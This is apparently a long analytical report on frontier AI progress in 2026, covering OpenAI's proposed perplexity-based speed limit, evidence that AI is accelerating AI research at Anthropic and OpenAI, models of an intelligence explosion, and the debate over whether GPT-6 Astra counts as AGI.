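| Expected next window | 0.68–0.70 | 1.97–2.01 | 50–51% | Unknown |

These differences look small compared with the differences in what the models can do. The Free Press Journal reports that OpenAI had been giving its models open mathematics problems for more than a year. After it upgraded to a model at about 0.76, answers to long-standing questions began appearing one after another in a single Slack thread. Pachocki expects more new abilities between 0.68 and 0.70, but OpenAI doesn't know what they will be and may not be testing for them.

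All the scores come from a fixed snapshot of OpenAI's own code, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*. Private code is useful here because a model is unlikely to have memorised it. Weights & Biases' *OpenAI opens up about Pre-training GPT-4.5* reports that OpenAI deliberately kept such data out of GPT-4.5's training. Pachocki concedes that code is a poor guide to the general ability of older models such as GPT-2 and GPT-3.

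The Microsoft score is the only one from another developer. HeadTopics' *OpenAIがAIの進化を測る内部指標「パープレキシティ」を公開* reports that Microsoft AI tested MAI-2 Base on the same evaluation data and that the model scored close to the base model behind GPT-5.6 Sol. Exame's *Microsoft usa 16 mil chips da Nvidia para treinar sua nova aposta* (2026), which calls the model MAI-Base-2, says Microsoft was still post-training it in mid-October. Developers can therefore use this measure to compare base models before the products are finished.

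### Why a smooth curve can come with unexpected abilities

Developers can often forecast a large model's loss by training several small ones and extending the trend. They have no comparable way to forecast the loss at which a model will start to solve open mathematics problems, partly because the loss averages over all tokens, most of which have nothing to do with any given skill.

Suppose one token in 1,000 depends on a difficult kind of reasoning. A model learns to do it, and the probability it assigns to the right answer on those tokens rises from 1% to 90%. The loss on those tokens falls by 4.5, but the average loss falls by only 0.0045, which is too small to notice on a curve that has dropped by 0.23 since GPT-3.5.

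A small improvement can also matter much more in a long task, because errors accumulate over many steps. Raising a model's success rate per step from 90% to 99% increases its chance of completing a 50-step proof from about 0.5% to 61%, while the loss on those steps falls by less than 0.1.

Some abilities also remain unused until developers find a way to draw them out. According to OpenAI, GPT-4 could already make good use of step-by-step reasoning, and later training built on this to produce modern reasoning models. A base model's score may therefore reflect abilities that nobody has yet seen it use. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher quoted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026), commented that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which scores.

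The main attraction of a perplexity limit is that it can apply to dangers nobody has listed, whereas a rule against a specific danger, such as helping novices make pathogens, works only if somebody thinks to test for it. The main difficulty is that regulators don't know where a dangerous ability will appear, so they can't set the limit just short of it. They can only leave a margin and guess how wide it should be. The 0.76 model is already within 0.06 of OpenAI's expected window, a smaller gap than the 0.08 between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

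OpenAI also offers only weak evidence that the scores caused the abilities it paired with them. It matched the two after the fact, using a handful of its own models, while its post-training methods were also improving. A model at 0.76 might have solved few open problems if OpenAI had not also trained it to reason at length. The expected window is therefore better treated as a warning than as a forecast.

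### Different tokenizers and different data

Mint's *Explained* lists the weaknesses that OpenAI acknowledges. The first is that developers are hard to compare, because they train on different mixtures of data and test on different datasets. Mowshowitz adds that they use different tokenizers, the programs that split text into tokens.

Suppose two models predict the same file equally well, each with a total loss of 250. The first model's tokenizer splits the file into 250 tokens, so its average loss per token is 1.00 and its perplexity is 2.72. The second model's tokenizer uses longer tokens and splits the file into 225, so its average loss is 1.11 and its perplexity is 3.04. The second model looks worse only because its tokens are longer. Testers can correct for this by dividing the total loss by the number of characters in the file, which is the same for both models.

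The problem may affect OpenAI's own series. Mowshowitz notes a concern that the scores may not account for a change of tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. The newer tokenizer has about twice as many possible tokens, and tokenizers with larger vocabularies usually split text into fewer, longer pieces. If OpenAI didn't correct for this, its graph may understate progress after GPT-4.

Differences in training data are harder to correct for. A developer that trains on more code will probably get a better score on OpenAI's test, even if its model has not improved at medicine or law. *Paloma* (Magnusson, Bhagia and colleagues, 2023) presents a benchmark designed around this problem, because a model that predicts one kind of text well may not predict others well. So the Microsoft comparison is suggestive at best. Microsoft AI's Mustafa Suleyman himself says developers' scores are not directly comparable,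 according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*.

Mowshowitz wants Anthropic, Google and others to publish their scores. At first, he cares most about how the score changes between successive models in a family, and he thinks comparisons between companies can wait. Comparing models within a family would avoid many of the problems above, as long as each developer kept its test data fixed and disclosed any change of tokenizer.

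Even within one family, the size of the test matters. OpenAI says it has only a small amount of held-out data. If losses on individual tokens were independent and had a standard deviation of 2, a test of 10,000 tokens would have a standard error of 0.02, a third of the difference between 0.76 and 0.70. Comparisons between models would be more precise, because every model takes the same test and a difficult file raises all their losses. More tokens would not help if OpenAI's code is unlike most other text.

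The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of OpenAI's graph is an artifact of how OpenAI measured it. Mowshowitz doubts this but accepts it is possible. Scores on a second private dataset, such as unpublished legal documents, would help settle the question. If the curve had the same shape there, quirks of OpenAI's code could not explain it.

### From GPT-4 to GPT-5.2

The graph shows little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later. Mowshowitz concludes that, apart from the larger GPT-4.5, nearly all of OpenAI's progress between 2023 and late 2025 came from post-training and the move to reasoning models.

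Other measures rose sharply over the same period. METR's 50% time horizon was about 61 times as long for GPT-5 as for GPT-4, and the Epoch Capabilities Index rose by about 29 points between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 Pro. Anyone who tracked only perplexity would have missed these gains.

OpenAI acknowledges this weakness. Writing out a chain of reasoning makes a model far more capable but does not lower its perplexity. A company could therefore stay within a perplexity limit and still build much more capable systems through post-training. Pachocki proposes using other measurements alongside perplexity, and the record from 2023 to 2025 suggests that any limit would have to rely heavily on them.

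Pretraining began to improve again with GPT-5.3. Mowshowitz describes a huge leap from GPT-5.2 to GPT-6.2 and a further gap to OpenAI's next internal model. He takes the scores as further evidence that progress in capabilities is accelerating. The steady rise of Epoch's index supports that view less. Pretraining gains may have replaced slowing post-training gains, or they may not yet have shown up fully in released products. The steep fall in perplexity is good evidence that OpenAI's pretraining improved, but weaker evidence that its finished systems are improving faster than before.

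### What a lower score is worth

Google DeepMind researchers have pointed out that a low perplexity doesn't mean a model is accurate, PYMNTS reports. If many people on a forum repeat the same medical myth, a model can lower its perplexity by predicting the myth. OpenAI accepts that perplexity doesn't correspond directly to any task people care about, but values it as a sign that new abilities may be coming.

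Nobody knows the lowest possible loss, either. OpenAI expects it to be above zero because programmers make some choices that no model could predict, such as whether to name a variable "total" or "sum".

Suppose the lowest possible loss on OpenAI's code is 0.60. A model at 0.76 then has 0.16 of avoidable loss, and reaching 0.70 would remove 38% of it. If the minimum is 0.30, the same improvement would remove only 13%. OpenAI expects progress to look slower as models approach the minimum, but expects each small reduction in loss to bring a larger increase in intelligence. A limit that let loss fall by the same amount each year could therefore permit increasingly large gains in ability.

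In comments that Mowshowitz collected, two METR employees still saw value in the measure. Ajeya Cotra called perplexity a natural metric to track and to build limits around. The other employee, who posts as Tenobrus, was not sure it was exactly the right metric but thought it was much better than computing power alone, because much of the recent acceleration in AI research seems to come from using computing power more efficiently.

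Microsoft's model may be an example. Suleyman told employees in October that the company's base model was stronger than the one behind GPT-5.6 Sol and needed a quarter of the computing power, according to Mint's *Microsoft AI CEO claims its model beats OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 using less compute*. If he is right, a cap on computing power set halfway between the two amounts would have blocked OpenAI's model and allowed Microsoft's, even though the two models predict code about equally well.

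## Is AI speeding up its own development?

A developer can build a stronger model by buying more chips or by finding methods that get more out of the chips it has. AI systems now do part of the research needed to find those methods. People often conflate three claims: that AI writes most of the code at the leading companies, that AI makes their research faster, and that faster research produces AI that speeds up research still more.

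If AI agents write 90% of a laboratory's code but every new idea has to wait three weeks for a training run, the researchers type less but don't get results any sooner. Even if agents double the pace of research, progress can still slow as the easy improvements run out. If the next model takes three times as much work as the last, it will take longer to develop, though less time than it would without AI.

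Some people use "recursive self-improvement" for any feedback from AI to AI research, while others reserve it for faster-than-exponential growth or for development without people, according to a note by METR (2026). *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) sets a stricter test than feedback alone. An AI system has to help build a new one that is better at making improvements, either because it needs less work for the same gain or because it gets a bigger gain from the same resources. The new system then has to do the same for the next, and so on.

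### How much of the code AI writes

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI's share of the code Anthropic approves rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) notes that the number of lines of code each Anthropic engineer merged per day rose about eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026.

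Neither number measures the pace of research. Suppose an engineer writes 100 lines of code a day, and an AI agent starts adding 400 lines of dashboards and one-off checks that she used to do without. AI now writes 80% of her code and the total has risen fivefold, but the experiment she is waiting for finishes no sooner. For this reason, a writer for Redwood Research, an AI safety non-profit, guessed that engineers would be less than twice as productive even if AI wrote 90% of their code. People also have to review all the code, and this has become the constraint at Anthropic, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*.

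### How much of the research AI does

In September 2026 Anthropic published a broader measure, its R&D Automation Index. The index uses Epoch AI's scale, as Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* describes. At level AL0, AI has no part in the work. At AL3 it does large portions of a task under close human direction. At AL4, which Anthropic calls "leads", it does most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises, and at AL5 it works without human involvement. Anthropic rated 26% of its AI research and development at AL4 in August, up from less than 1% in February. It rated more than 90% at AL3 or above, and none at AL5.

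Anthropic built the index from Slack messages and other internal records. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, the company acknowledges that developers have no standard method for such measurements and that using AI to evaluate AI's work carries risks. The index would also rise if Claude took over tasks from people but finished them no faster.

In 2025 Altman promised that OpenAI would have an "automated research intern" by September 2026, and on 6 September the company announced that it had one. Gear Live's *OpenAI Says It Built an ‘Automated Research Intern’* (2026) reports that OpenAI defines this as a system that does well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI judged for itself whether it had met this definition, which sets no success rate. That omission matters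 because in October the company's agents still couldn't finish most four-to-eight-hour tasks on their own. OpenAI's next target is an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

OpenAI also reported 3.1 days of agent work for each day of human work. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that this ratio measures how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not how many researchers they could replace. OpenAI came closer to measuring the agents' value when it asked its researchers what they would give up to keep coding agents for three months. The median answer was 40% of their team's headcount. If they meant it, six people with agents are worth ten without, so agents make each person about 1.7 times as productive. This estimate still rests on opinions about productivity, which have been wrong before.

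### Trials of AI's effect on research

In a 2025 trial, METR had experienced open-source developers work on real tasks from their own projects and randomly chose which tasks they could use AI for. The developers took 19% longer with AI, yet believed afterwards that it had made them about 20% faster. The trial used tools from early 2025, so the slowdown is probably out of date. The developers' misjudgement is still a reason for caution about the newer evidence, most of which is self-reported. Cunningham and colleagues list a gain of 1.4 to 2 times in METR's 2026 survey of technical workers and about 4 times among Anthropic staff using Claude Mythos Preview. They consider the Anthropic figure very likely too high.

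Agents working alone have had mixed results. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis and colleagues, 2026) describes two case studies in which agents did the engineering, but the researchers who had originally worked on the questions rejected the results. METR tried a task with a clearer goal, the NanoGPT speedrun, in which the public competes to train a small language model as quickly as possible. The Decoder reports that contestants had made training 33 times as fast in 82 steps. METR gave six AI models an already highly optimised version and a budget of up to $10,000, but they made only small contributions. METR estimates, with some uncertainty, that the same money spent on human work would have produced a speed-up of about 4%.

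Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare an agent to a robot that helps pick apples and takes the low-hanging ones. People had already found the easy improvements in the speedrun, so agents could do poorly there and still find plenty to improve in code that nobody has had time to optimise.

Naam's finding that the 80% horizon on OpenAI's own tasks grew slowly from June to October is harder to dismiss. The horizon should have grown faster if agents had suddenly become much more useful to researchers.

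### METR's investigation of Anthropic

Anthropic has set a threshold, the point at which AI speeds up its research enough to make two years of progress in one. The company said in an August risk report that it had not reached this point, according to Rodriguez in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*. It had also estimated that doubling overall progress would take roughly ten times the productivity gain it was seeing. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* disputes that estimate. Ten times a fourfold gain is fortyfold, but the post's guess is that progress would double if people worked only about five times as fast. If that is right, either Anthropic was already close to its threshold or its staff had overestimated how much Claude helped them.

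METR then spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data. In November it concluded that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had from March 2024 to October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR's best guess was that Anthropic's use of its own AI accounted for about 80% of the speed-up. Taken literally, these estimates imply that AI alone had raised the rate to about 1.8 times its old level, just short of Anthropic's threshold. The same calculation gives 1.2 and 2.6 times at the ends of METR's range. Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron* reports that Anthropic had meanwhile told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" its definition of dramatically accelerated progress.

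One of METR's main pieces of evidence was a graph of test scores for every model Anthropic has built, including three internal ones better than anything public. The line becomes about twice as steep around October 2025. The size of such a change can depend heavily on where the analyst puts the bend. Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* gives Anthropic's own estimates from the spring, in which growth rises from 15.5 to 28.8 index points a year if the bend is at Claude Opus 4.5, and from 15.7 to 67.4 if it is at Opus 4.6.

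Epoch's index, which covers the whole industry, rose steadily over the same period. Both findings can be true. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro set a record in December 2025 and Anthropic's Fable 5 set one the following June, so some of Anthropic's gain may have come from catching up with OpenAI and passing it. Epoch also can't test the internal models that METR saw.

A steeper trend doesn't show what caused it, either. Epoch AI notes that the acceleration of 2024 roughly coincided with the rise of reasoning models, when AI wrote very little of the developers' code. METR considered other explanations and concluded that Anthropic's growing computing power was not the source of the speed-up, and that hiring, new data or a research breakthrough might have started it but could not explain why it lasted. Some sceptics still point to computing power. Anthropic's spending on it is growing even faster than its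 models' abilities.

Outsiders can't settle this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most convincing. Salvaggio (2026) adds in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* that Anthropic commissioned the report and was about to sell shares to the public. The doubling of Anthropic's pace is therefore better supported than the 80% share that METR attributes to AI.

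### When a speed-up feeds on itself

Suppose AI systems do all the research and the number of chips stays fixed. Let r be the number of times software efficiency doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort, meaning all the research done so far. Every time efficiency doubles, the same chips can run twice as many automated researchers. But good ideas become harder to find, and the next doubling takes 2^(1/r) times as much work as the last. Dividing the extra work by the extra workers gives:

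length of next doubling = 2^(1/r − 1) × length of last doubling

When r is 1, twice as many researchers face twice as much work, so the pace stays the same. When r is 1.2, the next doubling needs only 1.78 times as much work, so it takes 0.89 times as long. When r is 0.7, the next doubling needs 2.69 times as much work, so it takes 1.35 times as long. In the table, the first doubling takes four months in both cases.

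| Doubling | Total gain in efficiency | Length, r = 1.2 | Time elapsed, r = 1.2 | Length, r = 0.7 | Time elapsed, r = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 2 times | 4 months | 4 months | 4 months | 4 months |
| 2nd | 4 times | 3.6 months | 7.6 months | 5.4 months | 9.4 months |
| 5th | 32 times | 2.5 months | 16 months | 13 months | 40 months |
| 10th | 1,024 times | 1.4 months | 25 months | 58 months | 214 months |

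A thousandfold gain takes about two years in the faster case and almost 18 years when r = 0.7. But even in the slower case, efficiency more than quadruples in the first year, so an observer might need to see several doublings to tell which case she was in.

If r stayed at 1.2, infinitely many doublings would occur within about 37 months. That can't happen, because r must eventually fall below 1 as software approaches physical limits, though nobody knows how far away those limits are.

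Estimates of r are rough. Chan and colleagues rely on an analysis by Ho and Whitfill, whose central estimates for three subfields of AI research range from 1.2 to 1.9. The 90% intervals are much wider, at 0.73–2.09, 0.38–2.71 and 1.07–3.21, and only the last lies entirely above 1, the level below which the loop fades. Ho and Whitfill measured research labour by counting authors of published papers, which misses people in neighbouring fields. Computing power was also growing quickly during the period they studied. If some of the gains credited to better software depended on more chips, r would be lower with the number of chips held fixed. But most estimates leave out post-training, so the true value could be higher.

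Using the average of these estimates, Chan and colleagues calculate that full automation would make progress ten times as fast within about 17 months, if r stayed the same and nothing else slowed it. Their model has an extra parameter for how output responds to the size of the workforce, and its average value implies that doubling the number of researchers multiplies their total output by 2.6. That is surprisingly high, since researchers often duplicate each other's work. With the simpler formula above and the same r, the tenfold speed-up would take about 23 months.

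### When computing power is limited

Automated researchers and the experiments they propose both need chips. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that final training runs used only 10% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024, with the rest going to experiments. A laboratory that doubled its automated workforce without buying more chips might only have more experiments waiting to run.

In the r = 1.2 case, each doubling of efficiency takes 78% more work than the last. If a shortage of chips for experiments means that twice as many researchers get only 50% more done, the next doubling takes 1.78/1.5, or about 1.19, times as long as the one before, and a loop that had been accelerating slows down. The loop keeps accelerating only if doubling the workforce raises useful output by more than 78%.

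Much therefore depends on how large experiments have to be. Chan and colleagues conclude from limited data that software alone could not produce an explosive acceleration if experiments had to grow in proportion to the largest training runs. Researchers can already predict some results for large models from very small ones, and automated researchers might improve these predictions. But small experiments can understate the benefits of a new design. The transformer, the design behind modern language models, brings much larger gains when developers train with a lot of computing power than when they train with little.

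Time can also be a limit, since a frontier training run may take three months or more. Developers can partly avoid the wait by improving an existing model through post-training. They can also use revenue from better models to buy more chips, though building chip factories and data centres usually takes years.

### How strong the loop is today

Today's AI does only part of the research, so Cunningham and colleagues estimate how much more research each improvement in AI makes possible. They look for a "self-sustaining acceleration", in which AI progress keeps speeding up without growth in human labour or computing power.

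They measure AI ability with Epoch's index and estimate that doubling the efficiency of training adds about 4.5 points to a model's score. They also estimate that research effort and efficiency have both been tripling every year, which corresponds to an r of 1. For the loop to sustain itself, those 4.5 points must therefore at least double the effective research effort, an increase of about 15% per point.

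Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025. If Anthropic's engineers really became four times as productive over that period, each point corresponds to a productivity gain of about 9% (4^(1/16) = 1.09). On this estimate, AI is helping to improve AI, but not by enough to keep the acceleration going, because doubling efficiency increases research effort by only 48% instead of the required 100%.

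If the engineers' true gain was only twofold, each point was worth 4%, which is further below the threshold. But averaging over 16 points may hide a recent rise. METR's 2025 trial suggests that AI gave developers little or no help at the start of the period. If a fourfold gain came entirely from the last eight points, each of those was worth 19%, which is above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues also think the return has been rising, and they don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

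They suggest another way to estimate the return, using the share of a company's research budget spent on running AI agents. Across the range of values they give for the benefit of a more capable model, the minimum share needed for the loop to sustain itself falls between half the budget and all of it. They found no data on the actual share. OpenAI has said only that coding agents' share of its research computing grew 100-fold in the six months to July 2026.

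The loop could also start and then stall. Suppose training a model has two equally expensive steps and AI learns to improve only one of them. Making that step ten times cheaper would cut the total cost by 45%, and even making it free would cut the total by only 50%. AI might likewise become much better at coding and mathematics, where a computer can check the result, but not much better at other work. METR's finding about Anthropic applies only to well-specified tasks, so it is consistent with this kind of narrow acceleration.

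### The possibility of an intelligence explosion

Chan and colleagues consider what would happen if the loop did become strong enough. The paper has 22 authors, including the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark. They define an intelligence explosion as an AI-driven acceleration that compresses years of AI progress into months or less. They conclude that preliminary evidence suggests one is possible and that AI is on track to automate most AI research and development within a few years. They say policymakers should prepare now because there may be no time once an explosion begins.

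They don't claim that an explosion has begun. They think the productivity gains from AI are still below the threshold for one but probably getting closer to it. They base this on the calculation by Cunningham and colleagues, so the two papers' agreement on this point shouldn't count as independent confirmation.

Chan and colleagues base part of their argument on how many automated researchers a company could run. OpenAI can generate about 10 trillion tokens a day, and a model uses about 500,000 on a task that takes a person a working day. That is enough for 20 million researcher-days of work every day. They widen this estimate to between 2 million and 200 million, compared with the thousands of researchers that leading companies employ. The calculation assumes that an AI as good as an expert would cost no more to run than today's models, and that the company would reserve no capacity for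 customers.

The paper expresses less confidence about the effect of tasks that prove hard to automate. In theory, fast enough automation of software and hardware research could overcome these bottlenecks, but nobody has good data on which tasks will resist automation or how much they would slow the rest. Training data could be another constraint. An AI system can test a change to a program within minutes and learn from the result, whereas progress in biology may depend on slow and expensive experiments. AI could therefore become superhuman at programming and mathematics long before it does in other fields, which would give society more time to respond.

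Amodei makes a stronger claim about the present in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He says AI has advanced "drastically faster" since the summer, mainly because it is getting better at building its successors, and he gives this as one reason to slow down. METR's report supports this claim for Anthropic. To find out whether the same is happening at other companies, Chan and colleagues want governments to consider requiring AI companies to report how much of their research AI does and how they divide their spending between people, experiments and agents.

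## Has AGI already been reached?

Two executives said in September 2026 that AGI had been reached. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters "For me personally, I do think we're there" when the company released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the ‘AGI Era’ Has Arrived*. Three days later Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, wrote on X that "AGI has arrived". The AGI Society pointed out on 10 September that neither man had specified a definition or a test.

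### What Brockman and Huang claimed

Brockman hedged more than the headlines suggested. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that he left users to decide whether Astra meets the definition of AGI. Fortune (2026) reported that he had once expected AGI to arrive in a single moment but now thought it had come in pieces. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, recorded before the launch, he guessed that most people's threshold for AGI would be met by the previous model, Astra or the next one.

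His main reason was computer use. Until recently, engineers had to write a separate connector for each program they wanted a model to operate, and some programs don't allow one. Astra can use the screen, mouse and keyboard as a person does. In an earlier interview, which the website Versolexis transcribed, Brockman had predicted a "jagged" AGI, one with uneven abilities, that could still do almost any intellectual task people do on a computer. That is the closest he came to a criterion, and Astra doesn't clearly meet it. By OpenAI's own figures, it fails more than a quarter of the tasks in OSWorld 2.0 and more than half of the workflows in AutomationBench.

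OpenAI and Microsoft had removed AGI from their contract by then, so Brockman could offer a personal opinion without putting Microsoft's rights in question.

Huang's post also promoted Nvidia's chips, crediting them with training Astra and promising that 400,000 more were coming, according to The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026). It was his second such declaration of the year. He based the first on the popularity of AI agents, according to TechSpot's *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs*. He had also dismissed the term as effectively meaningless, according to TechRadar's *Jensen Huang once again declares that ‘AGI has arrived’*. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of the industry, asked whether Huang had a financial incentive to declare AGI. Huang plainly did. This doesn't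 make him wrong, but because he didn't define AGI, others have very little to check.

### The argument that language models already qualify

A much more careful case for yes had appeared in *Nature* seven months before Astra. Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026), in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, answered their title's question with a yes. The four authors work in philosophy, computer science, linguistics and data science. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

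1. Individual people have general intelligence.
2. General intelligence consists of breadth (ability in several areas, such as mathematics, language and practical reasoning) and depth (strong performance in each). It doesn't require perfection, mastery of every task, a human-like mind or superhuman ability.
3. We judge whether other people have it from their conversation and problem-solving, without looking inside their heads, and we should judge machines the same way.
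4. Current language models show breadth and depth comparable to people's.
5. So, insofar as individual people have general intelligence, current language models have it too.

Chen and colleagues support the fourth premise with three tiers of evidence, which Erika Johnson describes in an article for the University of California. The lowest is the level of the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in a text conversation. In March 2025, judges took OpenAI's GPT-4.5 for a human 73% of the time, more often than they did the real humans. The second, expert tier includes gold-medal results at olympiads and PhD-level problem-solving in several fields. Briefly's *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* quotes further examples, including scientific hypotheses that experiments later confirmed. Chen and colleagues think models have reached both tiers. They don't require the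 top tier, revolutionary discoveries, because hardly any person makes them.

In reply to most objections, they argue that a shortcoming that wouldn't disqualify a person shouldn't disqualify a machine. Models invent facts, but people have false memories. Models have no body, but Stephen Hawking's physical limitations did not diminish his intelligence. Models need far more examples than a child does, but a chess master who took ten years to reach a given strength plays as well as one who took one.

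The philosopher Tim Maudlin disputes the third premise in the comments on Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*. If a table listed a sensible reply to every possible conversation, a program that looked up its answers there would pass any typed test, yet nobody would call it intelligent. Maudlin concludes that good answers aren't enough to show intelligence. When a person gives them, we also know that a human brain produced them, and he considers this evidence rather than prejudice.

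Such a table couldn't exist, because a vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10^400 possible strings of 100 words, and the observable universe has only about 10^80 atoms. Maudlin replies that the example makes a conceptual point, so size is irrelevant, and that language models now prove an unintelligent system can give mostly good answers without being that big. The second reply assumes that language models are unintelligent, which is the question in dispute. His example does show that behaviour can't logically guarantee intelligence, but it is much weaker evidence about a model that solves previously unpublished puzzles, since no one could have stored the answers in advance. For anyone who defines AGI by performance, as Morris and colleagues do, the table would count as AGI.

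The second premise has a more serious problem. Chen and colleagues begin with a common informal definition, a system that can do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can. Daniel Story, another commenter, points out that they later call it "anthropocentric bias" to require tasks that involve a body, even though their own definition was about humans. *Turing cycles* (2026) makes the related complaint that they slip from "general intelligence" to "AGI".

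The difference between having general intelligence and meeting a definition of AGI matters most for autonomy. Chen and colleagues compare a language model to the Oracle of Delphi, which could be intelligent even if it only answered questions. Will Conner objects on Daily Nous that general intelligence may require forming new goals in unfamiliar situations, and that the comparison hardly addresses this. Even if the Oracle is intelligent, it would not be AGI under OpenAI's charter, whose definition covers only "highly autonomous systems". Chen and colleagues therefore make a good case in *Nature* that models have a general kind of intelligence, but they don't establish that models meet the definitions most people have in mind when they ask about AGI.

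Blaise Agüera y Arcas also thinks AGI is already here, because he believes generality came with language. He told Musser that language models differ from people in that their language and reasoning can't be cleanly separated. Patients who lose their language to brain damage can often still do mathematics or play chess.

### The argument that Astra falls short

The AGI Society compared Astra against tests that researchers have proposed since 1950, but Astra never took several of them. The Society could cite only evidence from earlier GPT models for Turing's test and the Lovelace Test, in which a machine must create something its designers can't explain. Others, such as Steve Wozniak's test of making coffee in a stranger's kitchen, would need a robot.

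The Society also warned against crediting Astra with another model's work. Within days of the two claims, OpenAI announced a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question about the equations of fluid flow. A more capable internal model had produced the proof, and Astra helped to formalise and check it. Most definitions other than OpenAI's charter apply to a single system, so when people say that "AI" can now do both office work and original mathematics, it matters whether one system does both.

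Marcus answered Huang by citing ten very different tasks that he and Miles Brundage, formerly of OpenAI, had proposed. The two had agreed that success at eight would be strong evidence of generality. Marcus thought Astra might manage one or two, according to Diario TI's *Jensen Huang afirma que Astra de OpenAI marca la llegada*. The consultancy Forrester objects in *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* that several of the ten look more like superintelligence. If so, a system could score low on them and still have human-level ability, because most people would score badly too.

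Toby Walsh, of the University of New South Wales, applied an easier standard by comparing Astra with an eight-year-old. In Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026), he expressed confidence that someone could find trivial things that a child of that age can do and Astra can't. He gave no example, so this is a prediction about what testers would find. It resembles the second stage of Shane Legg's test, in which a team looks for ordinary tasks that the system fails.

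Brockman cited Astra's most striking result, which came from ARC Prize. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that ARC Prize's president, Greg Kamradt, called Astra the best model the organisation had ever tested. Yet ARC Prize wrote that "we are not claiming that it is AGI". One reason for such restraint, according to Walsh, is that the test measures how well a system adapts to something new, which is only one part of human intelligence.

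Rebecca Johnson, an AI evaluation specialist at the University of Sydney, doesn't believe Astra has achieved AGI, because there is no definition stable enough to judge it by. The lack of a stable definition is a good reason to treat Brockman's claim as unproven, but it also means we can't say with confidence that he is wrong.

*Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) takes the most extreme position, that AGI is impossible. It rejects the argument that a computer could in principle do anything a brain does because brains are physical systems, and it cites audits of benchmarks to argue that rising scores prove little. Benchmarks do contain serious errors, as OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified showed. These errors are a reason to distrust the scores, but they are not evidence of what machines can never do.

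### The abilities said to be missing

Demis Hassabis listed more specific shortcomings in an April 2026 interview, summarised in Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028*. He said models don't keep learning from experience after training, and they lose track of information over long conversations and tasks. They solve difficult mathematics but still make basic logical mistakes, and their quality varies too much from one task to the next. The interview was five months before Astra came out, so his list may be partly out of date.

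Goertzel, who has used Astra, told Musser that it lacks a creative spark and does only what he could do himself, but faster. The second remark is a weak objection to calling it AGI, since a human-level system doesn't have to do anything he can't.

Continual learning seems to me the most important item, because so many jobs depend on it. Brockman answers that a model can write notes to itself in a "scratchpad" and read them later. He told Stratechery that this had worked far better than almost anyone expected two years earlier, and that it makes no difference whether a memory is stored in the model's parameters or in a file.

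He may well be right about facts. An assistant that writes down "Priya wants invoices by Thursday" will behave on Thursday as if it remembered. Skills are harder to write down. A trainee nurse who reads her predecessor's excellent notes is still worse at finding a vein than she will be after a year on the ward. Much desk work also relies on skills of this kind, such as sensing which clients are about to leave. Testers could find out whether notes are enough for such work by giving Astra and a group of new employees the same job for three months and seeing whether it improves as much as they do.

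### One system, six standards

Whether a model counts as AGI depends on which definition from the earlier sections one uses. The table applies six standards to GPT-6 Astra as OpenAI released it in September 2026.

| Standard | Verdict | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| "Emerging AGI", the first level of Morris and colleagues' grid | Met | ChatGPT already had this rating in 2023 |
| "Competent AGI", the second level | Untested | No benchmark covers most cognitive tasks; Astra's scores cover only some fields |
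| Legg's "minimal AGI" | Untested | No published result from his two-stage test; in December 2025 he expected every system to fail |
| Hendrycks and colleagues' 100% across ten domains | Untested | Their latest published score is GPT-5's 57%, with zero for storing long-term memories |
| OpenAI's charter | Not met | 41.4% on AutomationBench; Epoch found a later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, below the standard it expects of an employee |
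| Amodei's "powerful AI" | Not met | A system that fails most multi-step workflows can't be left alone for weeks, as his definition requires |

The verdict on the charter is the least certain. AutomationBench has no human score to compare with Astra's, and Epoch is a single small organisation whose work is unusual. GDPval could also count against the verdict, since even GPT-5.2 did well against professionals there. But concluding from GDPval that the charter's definition has been met would require leaving out physical labour. It would also require ignoring the word "autonomous", because people prepare the brief and files for each GDPval task.

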